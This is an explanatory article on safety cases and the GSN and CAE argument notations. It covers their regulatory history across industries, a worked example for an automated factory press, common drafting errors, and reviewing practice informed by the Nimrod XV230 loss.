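# Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence diagrams in safety cases

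## What a safety case is and which industries require one

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) are notations for drawing an argument as a diagram. Engineers use them mainly in safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system can be a reactor, a railway signalling scheme or a set of operating procedures. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the safety case, and a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor decides whether the argument holds. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, a general term that also covers arguments of the same form about security or reliability.

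Researchers at the University of York and consultants at the London firm Adelard developed the two notations in the 1990s. Both groups worked with British industries in which regulators had previously told operators how to build their systems but increasingly expected them to argue that those systems were safe.

### Hazard, risk and "acceptably safe"

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the likelihood that the hazard will do harm, combined with how bad the harm would be. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives water on a staircase as an example of a hazard, because someone could slip on it. An example of a risk is a worker's chance of dying in an accident at work in Great Britain in a given year, which is less than one in 100,000.

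The word "acceptably" is in the definition because no working system is free of risk. Safety also depends on the setting. Tim Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, suggests trying to argue that an ordinary house brick is safe. The brick is harmless in a wall and dangerous on the edge of a scaffold, so nobody can judge the claim until its author has said where the brick is.

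British law sets much of the standard for "acceptable". Employers must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of a safety measure, and may omit the measure only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

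ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a measure costs £3 million and prevents harm worth £2 million. It fails a cost-benefit test, but ALARP may still require it. The larger the initial risk, the further costs can exceed benefits before the employer may refuse. Usually nobody does this calculation, and HSE's inspectors instead compare an employer's controls with recognised good practice. They work from first principles when the technology is new or the hazard is high. HSE reminds its staff that a risk that meets the ALARP test can still kill someone.

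A British safety case must therefore explain why the operator has not reduced the risk further, even if the estimated risk is already low.

### Prescribing designs and setting goals

A regulator can prescribe the design. For a pressure vessel, it might specify the wall thickness, the type of relief valve and the inspection interval, and the operator shows compliance item by item. Alternatively, the regulator can set a goal, such as that the vessel must not rupture in any foreseeable condition, and ask the operator to argue that the chosen design meets it.

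In *Safety and Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Bishop (2010) of Adelard trace British interest in goal-based regulation to two official reports, the Robens Report of 1972 and Lord Cullen's 1990 report on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. They object to prescriptive rules mainly because an operator who has carried out every mandated action has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on the rules and the regulator who wrote them. Because rules are based on past experience, they can also be inappropriate or create new dangers in an industry that innovates, and can stop operators from adopting good practice as it changes. Bloomfield and Bishop also argue that detailed national rules obstruct trade between countries.

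Kelly similarly argues that the industries involved in Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash had safety standards and knew about safety, but that the designers and operators had failed to show they had thought about it systematically.

Prescriptive and goal-setting regulation both rest on safety arguments. Kelly observes that a prescriptive rule is an abbreviated argument, made by a third party who believed that meeting the rule implied some degree of safety. Under goal-setting regulation, the operator makes the argument instead. The operator knows the system best but also has the strongest interest in a favourable conclusion. Compliance is also less certain, as HSE concedes that operators and inspectors alike can find it difficult to judge whether a risk is ALARP. HSE's reliance on good practice reintroduces something close to rules.

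### Why engineers began to draw the argument

Safety cases were at first prose reports, often very long. Kelly reviewed a number of them and found that authors would supply hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how individual failures combine to cause an accident) without explaining how the analysis related to the safety objectives. By 1995, safety cases were growing larger, more complex and more expensive as systems became more integrated and certification standards more demanding, according to *Safety Case Development* by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid.

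Writing the reasoning out did not always help. Kelly reproduces an anonymized passage from a real industrial safety case that discusses a "hazard 17" with many cross-references to other documents. A patient reader eventually works out that the engineers have yet to introduce the operating limits meant to control the hazard, and are still collecting data on how big the problem is. A reviewer could easily miss this, even though they would want to know it before almost anything else.

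Both groups of developers drew on a model from philosophy, or at least arrived at something similar. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin divided everyday arguments into parts with different functions. For example, the claim might be that a bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry. The data are that it carried a 40-tonne test load last month without damage. The warrant is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, in this case that a bridge that has carried twice a given load unharmed can carry that load. The rebuttal is a circumstance in which that inference fails, such as a flood having since washed out the foundations. Separating these parts lets someone who doubts the claim say whether they distrust the test record or accept it and question the rule. Those two objections are easy to confuse in continuous prose.

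### How the two notations developed

GSN began in the early 1990s in ASAM-II, the second phase of a University of York project called A Safety Argument Manager. Its partners included Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register. According to the university's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, the York group tried to apply Toulmin's model directly in the first ASAM project, and found that industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. An argument about an aircraft, for example, has to start with the whole aircraft and work down to its components. The group therefore borrowed from requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what a system must do. Methods in that field, such as KAOS, broke a broad goal into smaller ones, which is why GSN calls a claim a "goal".

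Early results at Rolls-Royce and elsewhere were promising but inconsistent, because nobody had defined the notation properly. Kelly, who had joined York as a research student in 1994, defined it in a 1998 doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, which explained what each element meant and gave a step-by-step method for building a diagram. The thesis also covered reuse and maintenance, which Kelly developed in papers with John McDermid, York's professor of software engineering. *Safety Case Patterns* notes that engineers in the same field kept returning to the same lines of argument, and proposes recording these as reusable patterns. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* covers what happens after approval, when changes in the design, the regulations or the evidence may each undermine part of the original argument.

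Citations of the thesis differ on its date. Some give 1999, probably because York also issued it as departmental report YCST 99/05, which is how the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Library* lists it. The current GSN standard gives 1988, which is a misprint, since Kelly did not arrive at York until 1994.

Users from industry and universities worked from 2007 to 2011 to agree on a common definition of GSN, and published the first GSN Community Standard in November 2011. A second version followed in January 2018 with clarifications and minor corrections. The third, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), made larger changes, including a standard way to draw challenges to an argument, so diagrams could now include something like Toulmin's rebuttal.

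CAE grew out of nuclear work by Bloomfield, Bishop and their colleague Froome, who had been involved in the public inquiry into the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s. They first wrote down their ideas in a European research project called SHIP, developed them in a British nuclear research programme, and published them in 1998 in a manual called ASCAD. They describe the approach as similar to Toulmin's, though they arrived at it somewhat independently.

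*A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) sets out the three elements that give CAE its name. A claim is about a property of the system, such as its reliability or response time. Evidence can come from the design, the development process, testing or earlier use in the field. The argument links the two, and may be a formal proof, a statistical inference or a qualitative appeal to factors such as staff experience and compliance with a quality standard. Bishop and Bloomfield also recommended supporting an important claim with two independent arguments, based on different evidence, so that the claim would still have support if one argument were flawed.

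The two schools differed over how much to include in the diagram. York's notation, GSN, has separate symbols for context and assumptions. Bloomfield and Bishop thought that these were usually too rich and complicated for a box and belonged in written narrative attached to the diagram. Adelard's software tool, ASCE, nevertheless draws both GSN and CAE diagrams. By York's account, most of the tool's 3,000 licensed users were using it for GSN in 2013.

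### Nuclear power

No general rule requires a safety case to include a diagram. The international standard on the structure of assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines terms such as claim, inference and evidence but does not prescribe a form of presentation. Requirements to produce a safety case are specific to particular industries, the first of which was civil nuclear power in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case there to 1965 and lists health care, high-rise buildings and AI among the later adopters.

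The Nuclear Installations Act forbids anyone to operate a nuclear installation without a licence and lets the regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), attach conditions. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, explains that Licence Condition 23(1) of the standard licence creates the duty to produce an adequate safety case. The case must demonstrate that operations are safe and identify the limits the operator must stay within.

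ONR expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. One of its sample claims is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, both in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The vocabulary matches CAE, but *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, tells them not to insist on any notation, so a licensee can satisfy the condition in prose. ONR wants the licensee to disclose where it has used artificial intelligence to draft the text or compile the arguments.

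Assessing the software in the computer-based protection system at Canada's Darlington reactor took around 50 person-years, which Bishop and Bloomfield thought was probably more than it took to write. The delay to start-up cost many millions of dollars in lost income. They used the example to argue that engineers should build the safety case alongside the design, when they can still drop a design whose safety would be too expensive to demonstrate.

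### Rail

The European standard EN 50129 requires a safety case for electronic railway signalling and prescribes its main parts, including a definition of the system and reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety. It does not require a diagram. GSN is recommended practice. York's account cites a 2013 international rail industry handbook that calls it a "useful technique" for structuring safety cases. Kelly lists two British rail projects that used GSN, the re-signalling of the Dorset coast line and the Jubilee Line Extension of the London Underground.

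Lord Cullen wrote in the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision that a duty to produce safety cases should make people think hard about how to reduce risks. ONR passes this remark on to its nuclear inspectors. Drawing a diagram after the engineering is finished, to satisfy an assessor, does little to encourage that thinking.

### Aviation

In civil aviation, the safety case became established in air traffic control. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority drafted goal-based rules for air traffic software in 1998, in CAP 670 SW01, and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later made proposals with similar top-level goals. York states that Eurocontrol's 2006 *Safety Case Development Manual* requires documented GSN arguments in any safety case report, but Bloomfield and Bishop describe the manual as guidance, with some examples and an introduction to GSN. Their description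 seems safer, because York was compiling evidence of its own influence at the time, though GSN clearly became the usual notation in European air traffic management. Kelly names Swedish air traffic control as one user.

DO-178B, the standard for software on board civil aircraft in the 1990s, called for an "accomplishment summary". Bishop and Bloomfield treated this as equivalent to a safety case requirement.

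The 1997 revision of Britain's Defence Standard 00-55 was the first standard to require a safety case for software, and the Ministry of Defence later merged it into the broader Defence Standard 00-56. In British military aviation, Regulatory Article 1205 requires an Air System Safety Case for whole aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the system's risks because the operator understands the system.

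Here too the diagram is optional. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the Ministry of Defence's ASEMS Online guidance to its projects, states that a case built some other way is not necessarily inferior, and warns that a poorly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour. In practice GSN dominates British defence work. *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction* (Chinneck, Pumfrey and Kelly, 2004) describes a typical use, in a project to replace a helicopter's mechanical flight controls with an electronic fly-by-wire system. The engineers chose GSN because they expected it to be easy to build and clear to review. Having a safety case does not guarantee safety, since the Royal Air Force Nimrod that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 had one.

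Three quarters of British military aircraft are often said to have a GSN-based safety case. The figure comes from York's statement for the 2014 national assessment of university research, which attributes it to Adelard. York invented the notation, and Adelard sells software for drawing it, with defence as its largest market. York doesn't list the aircraft, date the count or define "GSN-based". Adelard was well placed to know its customers, and the figure fits other signs that GSN dominates the sector, but it is a vendor's estimate from more than a decade ago.

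### Road vehicles

Carmakers adopted safety cases later, through industry standards. ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires the supplier of such a system to provide a safety case. According to York's account, Part 10 of the standard cites Kelly's thesis and mentions GSN as a suitable technique but does not require it. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, makes the safety case its central requirement and lets the developer choose the notation.

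Engineers had used GSN for one driverless vehicle before UL 4600 appeared in 2020. York lists the autonomous passenger pods at Heathrow's Terminal 5 among the systems with GSN safety cases. The pods run on their own track, so the context of the argument is far easier to define than it is for a car on a public road.

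## How to draw the argument in each notation

Both notations put the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. They differ mostly in what the author must write in between. GSN has more symbols, but it has a public standard with a worked example, so it is easier to start with.

### The elements of GSN

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines six core elements of GSN. Each has its own shape, so a reader can tell a claim from an assumption without reading the text.

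| Element | Shape | Content | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | A sentence that can be true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the sub-claims support the claim above | "Argument by…" or "Argument across…" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | A noun phrase, such as "Inspection report" |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | A definition, or a reference to a document that sets the scope | A noun phrase or a sentence |
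| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Something the author relies on without supporting it | A sentence |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The reason for a claim or strategy | A sentence |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. SupportedBy, with a solid arrowhead, can run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. A strategy can't connect directly to evidence, so the author must state a claim that the evidence supports. InContextOf, with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification.

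The diagram must not contain loops. If claim A rests on claim B and B rests on A, neither has any support. But one claim or test report can support several claims above it. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has left that line of argument unfinished.

An author who draws arrows from a goal to its sub-goals asserts that the sub-goals together are enough to establish the goal, which is a much stronger commitment than saying that they are relevant. The arrows form a single inference, so a critic has to challenge all of them at once. An arrow to a solution likewise means that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. A goal with two strategies needs both. An author who wants to offer the second as a back-up, as Bishop and Bloomfield recommended for important claims, has to say so in words.

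Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to, while a justification applies only to that element. An assumption near the top of a large diagram can therefore apply to claims many pages away. Software can help keep track of this. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) encodes the standard's rules so that a program can check and query a diagram. If someone marks an assumption as invalid, the program marks the claim that depends on it. An engineer can also search for every bottom-level claim that has no evidence.

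### Six steps, applied to a factory press

Kelly's method builds the diagram from the top down. The working group illustrates it with a fictional automated press at a factory, the CCC Whatford Plant.

1. State the top claim, which is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within the plant. "Interlocks fitted to machinery" would be a poor top claim, because the reader wants to know whether the risk has fallen, and interlocks are only a means to that.
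2. Give the context of the claim. The author attaches references that define the press's design, its operation and the plant. The working group leaves "acceptably safe" undefined, on the grounds that the argument beneath it explains what the words mean.
3. Choose a strategy by asking what would convince the reader. The example has two strategies, which are to address every identified operating hazard and to show compliance with every applicable standard and regulation.
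4. Give the context of the strategy. "All identified operating hazards" means little without a list, so the author attaches one. If the reader might doubt the strategy itself, the author should add a justification.
5. Carry out the strategy. The list contains three hazards, so the author writes three claims and returns to step 1 with each of them.
6. Cite evidence once a claim is specific enough for a document to support it directly. The reference should point to the relevant section where possible, not the whole document.

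One hazard is that the drive machinery could trap an operator's hands. Two claims address this hazard. The first is that a safety cage surrounds the moving parts, and the second is that the press halts if anyone tampers with the cage. An inspection report supports the first claim, but the second still needs an argument.

```
G1  Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant
    [Context: C1 press design, C2 press operation, C3 the plant]
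  S1  Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards
      [Context: C4 list of identified operating hazards]
    G2  "Hands trapped by plunger" is sufficiently mitigated (undeveloped)
    G3  "Hands trapped by drive machinery" is sufficiently mitigated
      G8  Safety cage surrounds motor, clutch and drive belts
        G10  Design of press provides adequate protection features
          Sn11  Inspection report
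      G9  Press halts safely if anyone tampers with cage (undeveloped)
    G4  "Upper body trapped by drive machinery" is sufficiently
        mitigated (undeveloped)
  S2  Argument of compliance with applicable standards and regulations
      [Context: C5 list of standards and regulations]
    G5  Press complies with work equipment regulations (undeveloped)
    G6  Press complies with machinery regulations (undeveloped)
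    G7  Press electronics comply with IEC 61508 (undeveloped)
```

The bottom of this example is weaker than it looks. G10 is supposed to establish G8, but a press could have adequate protection features without having a cage. G10 is also broader than the claim it supports, although claims should become more specific further down the diagram. The working group itself advises that the claim directly above a solution should state exactly which property of the evidence the argument relies on. A better claim would be "Inspector found the cage in place around the motor, clutch and drive belts".

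### When the evidence falls short

Authors often find near the bottom of a branch that the evidence does not cover the lowest claim. Suppose the inspector looked at the cage around the motor and belts but never checked the clutch. The author can ask for another inspection. If that is impossible, the author has to weaken G8 to cover only the motor and belts, and then work back up the diagram. G3 no longer follows, because an operator could still catch a hand in the clutch. G1, the headline claim, then fails too, unless the author narrows it or finds another way to protect the operator.

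If a project has run tests and analyses for years without planning to write an assurance case, the author has to build the argument upward from the evidence, asking what each document shows. In an example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, the conclusions of a fault tree analysis support the claim that a hazard has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The introduction to the same analysis supports the claim that the analysts followed a company standard. These two claims together support the claim that the system meets its failure rate requirement for that hazard.

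After adding each higher claim, the author should read back down and check whether the claims below it are enough to support it. In the fault tree example, this might reveal that nobody has shown that the analysts were competent or ruled out a common cause behind several failures. Building upward can tempt an author to collect whatever claims the documents happen to support and declare them sufficient. The working group recommends it only to people with experience of GSN.

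### The same argument in CAE

A CAE diagram connects its claims, arguments and evidence with arrows that run upward from the evidence to the claim. CAE has no special symbol for context. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a version that puts context in general-purpose "other" nodes.

Basic CAE is very close to GSN. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* and *Goal structuring notation* illustrate a CAE claim and a GSN goal with the same sample sentences, such as "Unit testing is complete". The argument node is optional in basic CAE, as the strategy is in GSN.

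The bigger difference comes from CAE Blocks, a small set of standard argument steps. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived them from the structure of real cases. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, define five:

- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as one claim per hazard.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, such as an identical press that engineers have already tested.
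- Concretion makes a vague claim more precise, for example by replacing "acceptably safe" with a stated limit on risk.
- Calculation derives a value from other values, such as the failure rate of a cut-out circuit from the failure rates of its parts.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to evidence that directly supports it.

A block normally has a side-claim, which justifies the step from the lower claims to the claim above. For a decomposition over hazards, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires showing that the list contains all the hazards and that the argument considers them both individually and in combination. For the press, the side-claim could be "The three hazard claims cover all operating hazards, singly and in combination." Combinations matter because one power failure might release the plunger and disable the cage's automatic halt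 at once, even if each protection works well alone. Evidence for the side-claim might show that a competent team carefully applied an accepted method of hazard analysis.

In symbols, let H stand for all the hazard claims together, W for the side-claim and C for the claim above. The block asserts:

W → (H → C)

This is logically equivalent to:

(W ∧ H) → C

The side-claim is logically just another sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because its purpose is to ensure that the other sub-claims imply the conclusion.

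Here is the press argument in CAE Blocks, with a better claim above the inspection report:

```
C1  Press is acceptably safe to operate at Whatford
    [Other nodes: press design, press operation, the plant]
  A1  Concretion: define "acceptably safe"
      W1  The plant's safety criteria are a suitable definition
    C2  Press meets the plant's safety criteria
      A2  Decomposition by criterion
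        C3  All operating hazards are sufficiently mitigated
          A3  Decomposition by hazard
              W2  C4, C5 and C6 cover all operating hazards,
                  singly and in combination
            C4  "Hands trapped by plunger" is sufficiently mitigated
            C5  "Hands trapped by drive machinery" is sufficiently mitigated
              A4  Decomposition by protective measure
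                  W3  Cage and automatic halt are enough together
                C7  Safety cage surrounds motor, clutch and drive belts
                  A5  Substitution: press as inspected for press in use
                      W4  Nobody has altered the cage since the inspection
                    C9  Inspector found cage around motor, clutch and belts
                      A6  Evidence incorporation
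                        E1  Inspection report
                C8  Press halts safely if anyone tampers with cage
            C6  "Upper body trapped by drive machinery" is sufficiently
                mitigated
        C10  Press complies with applicable standards and regulations
```

C4, C6, C8 and C10 have nothing below them, so they are unfinished. The outline omits the side-claims for A2 and A6. Bloomfield and colleagues often do the same to keep an outline short, but they note that a real case would have to state and justify the side-claims.

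The concretion step fills a gap in the GSN version, which leaves "acceptably safe" to be defined in the argument but then relies on hazards being "sufficiently mitigated", which is equally vague. The plant's criteria would have to state how low the risk from each hazard must be. The last two steps separate what the inspector observed from what the author wants to conclude, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as claims about "something measured" and "something useful". An inspection last March is good evidence of where the cage was then, and W4 covers the time since.

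### Which notation to use

The notations differ mainly in where they put the inference. In GSN, it is in the arrows between claims. A strategy only describes the inference, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises that an author should be able to delete every strategy without changing the logic. Without S1 in the press diagram, G2, G3 and G4 would still support G1. In CAE, Bloomfield and Rushby do not allow a claim to link directly to another claim. The author must put an argument node between them and justify the step there.

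The GSN press diagram includes no claim that the hazard list is complete, and the notation does not prompt the author to add one. The author can still write it as an ordinary goal, because a side-claim is logically another sub-claim. In another of the working group's examples, "All relevant hazards are identified" is a goal alongside "All hazard integrity requirements are met".

Bloomfield and Rushby also disagree with the working group about how strong each step should be. They want steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the upper claim must be true if everything below it is true. They argue that any weaker step contains a doubt that nobody has identified. The working group accepts that assurance arguments are generally inductive, meaning that they make their conclusions probable. In practice, the two positions differ less than they seem to. Nobody can be certain that a hazard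 list is complete, so adding W2 doesn't remove the uncertainty, but it does put it in its own box, where a reviewer can ask for evidence about it.

GSN has a detailed public standard, and many assessors in aviation and defence already know it. Its separate symbols also make assumptions easy to find. CAE is easier for newcomers, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses it because its visual syntax is less complicated than GSN's. CAE's blocks also help an author start from a blank page by reducing what Bloomfield and Rushby call the "bewilderment of choice", but they make the diagram longer. The press argument has two strategies in GSN, but six argument nodes and four side-claims in CAE.

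If the assessor already reads GSN, it is probably best to use GSN and apply the discipline of CAE Blocks to it. At each step, the author can ask what else must be true for the conclusion to follow, and add that as a goal.

### Common drafting errors

The faulty versions below follow the kinds of mistake that the working group has seen in real diagrams.

| Error | Faulty version | Corrected version |
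|---|---|---|
| Several claims in one box | Goal: "The design accommodates common-cause and common-mode faults" | Two goals, one for each kind of fault |
| Evidence filed as context | Goal: "System meets its failure rate target"; context: "System fault tree" | The same goal, with the fault tree as a solution |
| A claim hidden in a strategy | Strategy: "All hazards are known and interlocks control them" | Strategy: "Argument by addressing each hazard"; goals: "The hazard list is complete" and, for each hazard, "Interlocks control this hazard" |
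| A leap from top claim to evidence | Goal: "Press is acceptably safe"; solution: "Inspection report" | Goals in between about each hazard, the cage and what the inspector found |

Hiding a claim in a strategy is probably the most serious of these errors, because the author can't attach evidence to it there and readers may not notice that it is unsupported. Labeling evidence as context has a similar effect, since readers treat context as background and may not ask whether it proves anything.

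The wording of a claim can also cause problems. The working group found at least five ways to read "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", including as a claim about the requirements and as a claim about the process of developing them. Words like "appropriate", "effective" and "timely" need a context that defines how to verify them. Claims that use "all" or "every" need checking, because the evidence may cover only the major hazards.

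### Patterns and modules

A GSN pattern is a reusable argument with blanks to fill in. The press author could write "Hazard {H} is sufficiently mitigated" once, with a solid ball on the arrow above to show that the claim repeats for each hazard. A hollow ball marks an optional branch, and a solid diamond marks a choice between branches. The pattern should come with a written description of when it applies and what work remains after using it. Otherwise, an engineer may copy the argument into a setting where its assumptions are false.

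In CAE, the equivalent is a template. Bloomfield and Rushby want a template to include the full justification for its argument, which experts can assess once and others can then reuse. The author of a new case still has to show that the template suits the system. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend keeping specialist material out of the diagram. In a teaching example about whether a teenager called Tim is a safe driver, they would put the statistics on young drivers in a separate document, written and checked by people who know the subject, and refer to it in the argument.

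Modules divide a large GSN argument into separate diagrams, which different teams can write. Basic CAE has no equivalent, according to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019). For example, the supplier of the press's electronics could argue in its own module that they comply with IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The press author would then cite that conclusion through an "away goal", a box that repeats a claim from another module and names that module. Citing the claim also asserts that the two modules have consistent contexts and assumptions. If the supplier assumed a monthly inspection and the plant inspects once a year, the press argument cannot rely on the claim, even though both boxes word it identically.

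## How to review the argument and guard against confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished about 18 months earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the loss and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

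### What the Nimrod safety case missed

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance*, published in the London Review of Books. It did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where the fire started, although fuel could touch pipes at 400 degrees there. Nimrods had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anyone.

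The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left much of the hazard analysis unfinished, with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among those nobody had closed. The customer nevertheless signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

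The Nimrod Review attributed much of the safety case's failings to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the conclusion treated the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave thought that the form of a safety case encourages confirmation bias. A case written to argue that an aircraft is safe, without examining what might make it unsafe, tends to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He made the same complaint about GSN, in which the author writes the conclusion in the top box before drawing any argument for it. He wrongly described GSN as a kind of fault-tree analysis, but the error doesn't affect his point. He had also seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort.

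A diagram can make gaps like the open hazards and the aircrew's absence harder to see, though a different notation would not have fixed them. Kelly had warned about diagrams that claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and only refer the reader to the hazard log, even though the log's entries are less clear-cut.

### Should engineers argue for danger instead?

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, made the general version of this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe are subject to confirmation bias: they will look for evidence that it is safe, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as showing that it is safe. She would instead ask them to show that the system is dangerous. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among several of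 Leveson's criticisms that echo Haddon-Cave's.

Confirmation bias may spread to the regulator, who reads the evidence in the order and terms the author chose. Peter Ladkin's mailing-list post *NYTimes* (2014) asked why the people who certify civil aircraft, mostly without safety cases, did not suffer from it just as badly. Another post on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported no systematic difference between assessors in the two systems and pointed out that some companies present the same case for the same equipment in both. These are practitioners' impressions, and even if they are right, they show only that safety cases are no worse than the alternative. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on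 safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms of safety cases but accept this one as credible.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable, but recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" and defining them as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". Kelly and McDermid had similarly advised him that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where work remains.

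British defence did not adopt the new name. The Military Aviation Authority still uses "Safety Case" and defines it as a compelling argument that a system "is safe for a given application" in a given environment. The Authority did accept much of the diagnosis, since its manual has a chapter on the Nimrod case and similar failures. It also admits that air safety cases have too often been collections of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claim. Renaming them would probably have changed little, because an author can assume that the risks are controlled just as easily as they can assume that the aircraft is safe.

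Ibrahim Habli and Kelly warned in 2007 that a diagram only depicts a safety case and can create "an illusion of truth". A reviewer therefore has to check the diagram against the system and the documents behind it.

### Five steps for a reviewer

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group sets out a review sequence, based on an earlier one by Kelly. The easier checks come first, and a reviewer who finds a serious problem can stop there, since an argument may look weak merely because the author expressed it badly. For the factory press, the steps would go as follows:

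1. Comprehension. Find the claims, strategies, assumptions and evidence, and check that each is in the right kind of box. The working group reports that reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument at all.
2. Form. Look for loops, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role. Most of the press's claims are still undeveloped, which is acceptable in an early draft but not in a case that someone is about to approve.
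3. Sufficiency of expression. Ask whether the author has explained enough for a reader to judge the argument. Here the reviewer should ask what "sufficiently mitigated" means before going any further.
4. Criticism. Ask whether the claims and evidence are strong enough to support the conclusion.
5. Audit of the evidence. Open the inspection report and check that it exists, that a competent person wrote it, and that it supports the claim.

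Of the review steps, the audit would most obviously have helped with the Nimrod, because anyone who counted the entries in the hazard log would have found that the analysis was unfinished.

Criticism takes the most expertise. The working group offers several tests for it, three of which reveal problems in the press argument. One is coverage, the extent to which the argument addresses the whole conclusion. The argument concludes that the press is safe to operate, but the three hazards it lists all involve somebody getting trapped. It doesn't address other hazards, such as electric shock or flying metal fragments.

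A reviewer checking for dependency asks whether apparently separate lines of support share a weakness. The safety argument for the press has one strand about hazards and another about compliance with regulations. If the engineers used the same hazard list for both, a hazard missing from the list would be missing from both strands.

Evidence is relevant if it is about the right thing. An inspection of an earlier model, or of this press before a refit, may reveal little about the press now in use. A reviewer should name the test that the argument fails, because the author can't tell what to fix from the comment "insufficient argument".

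The same tests are useful before an outside review. The working group suggests that someone independent of the drafting team imagine being responsible for accepting the case and ask what they would find unconvincing.

### Adding a defeater to the press argument

A defeater is a recorded doubt or objection that would undermine part of the argument if it proved correct. In version 3 of the GSN standard, a reviewer can draw one as an ordinary goal or solution, with a dashed arrow to whatever it challenges. A cross over a box or arrow marks it as defeated.

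Suppose a fitter photographs a gap in the press's safety cage in May. The reviewer adds a counter-claim, CG1, and cites the photograph:

```
G3  "Hands trapped by drive machinery" is sufficiently mitigated
  G8  Safety cage surrounds motor, clutch and drive belts
      <-- challenged by CG1
  G9  Press halts safely if anyone tampers with cage

CG1  Cage leaves a hand-sized gap beside the clutch
     <-- challenged by CSn2
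  CSn1  Fitter's photograph, May

CSn2  Inspector's photograph of a steel plate over the gap, June
```

CSn2 counters the objection, so the author crosses out CG1 and its arrow to G8, which restores G8. The reviewer can still challenge CSn2, for example by asking whether the photograph shows the right press.

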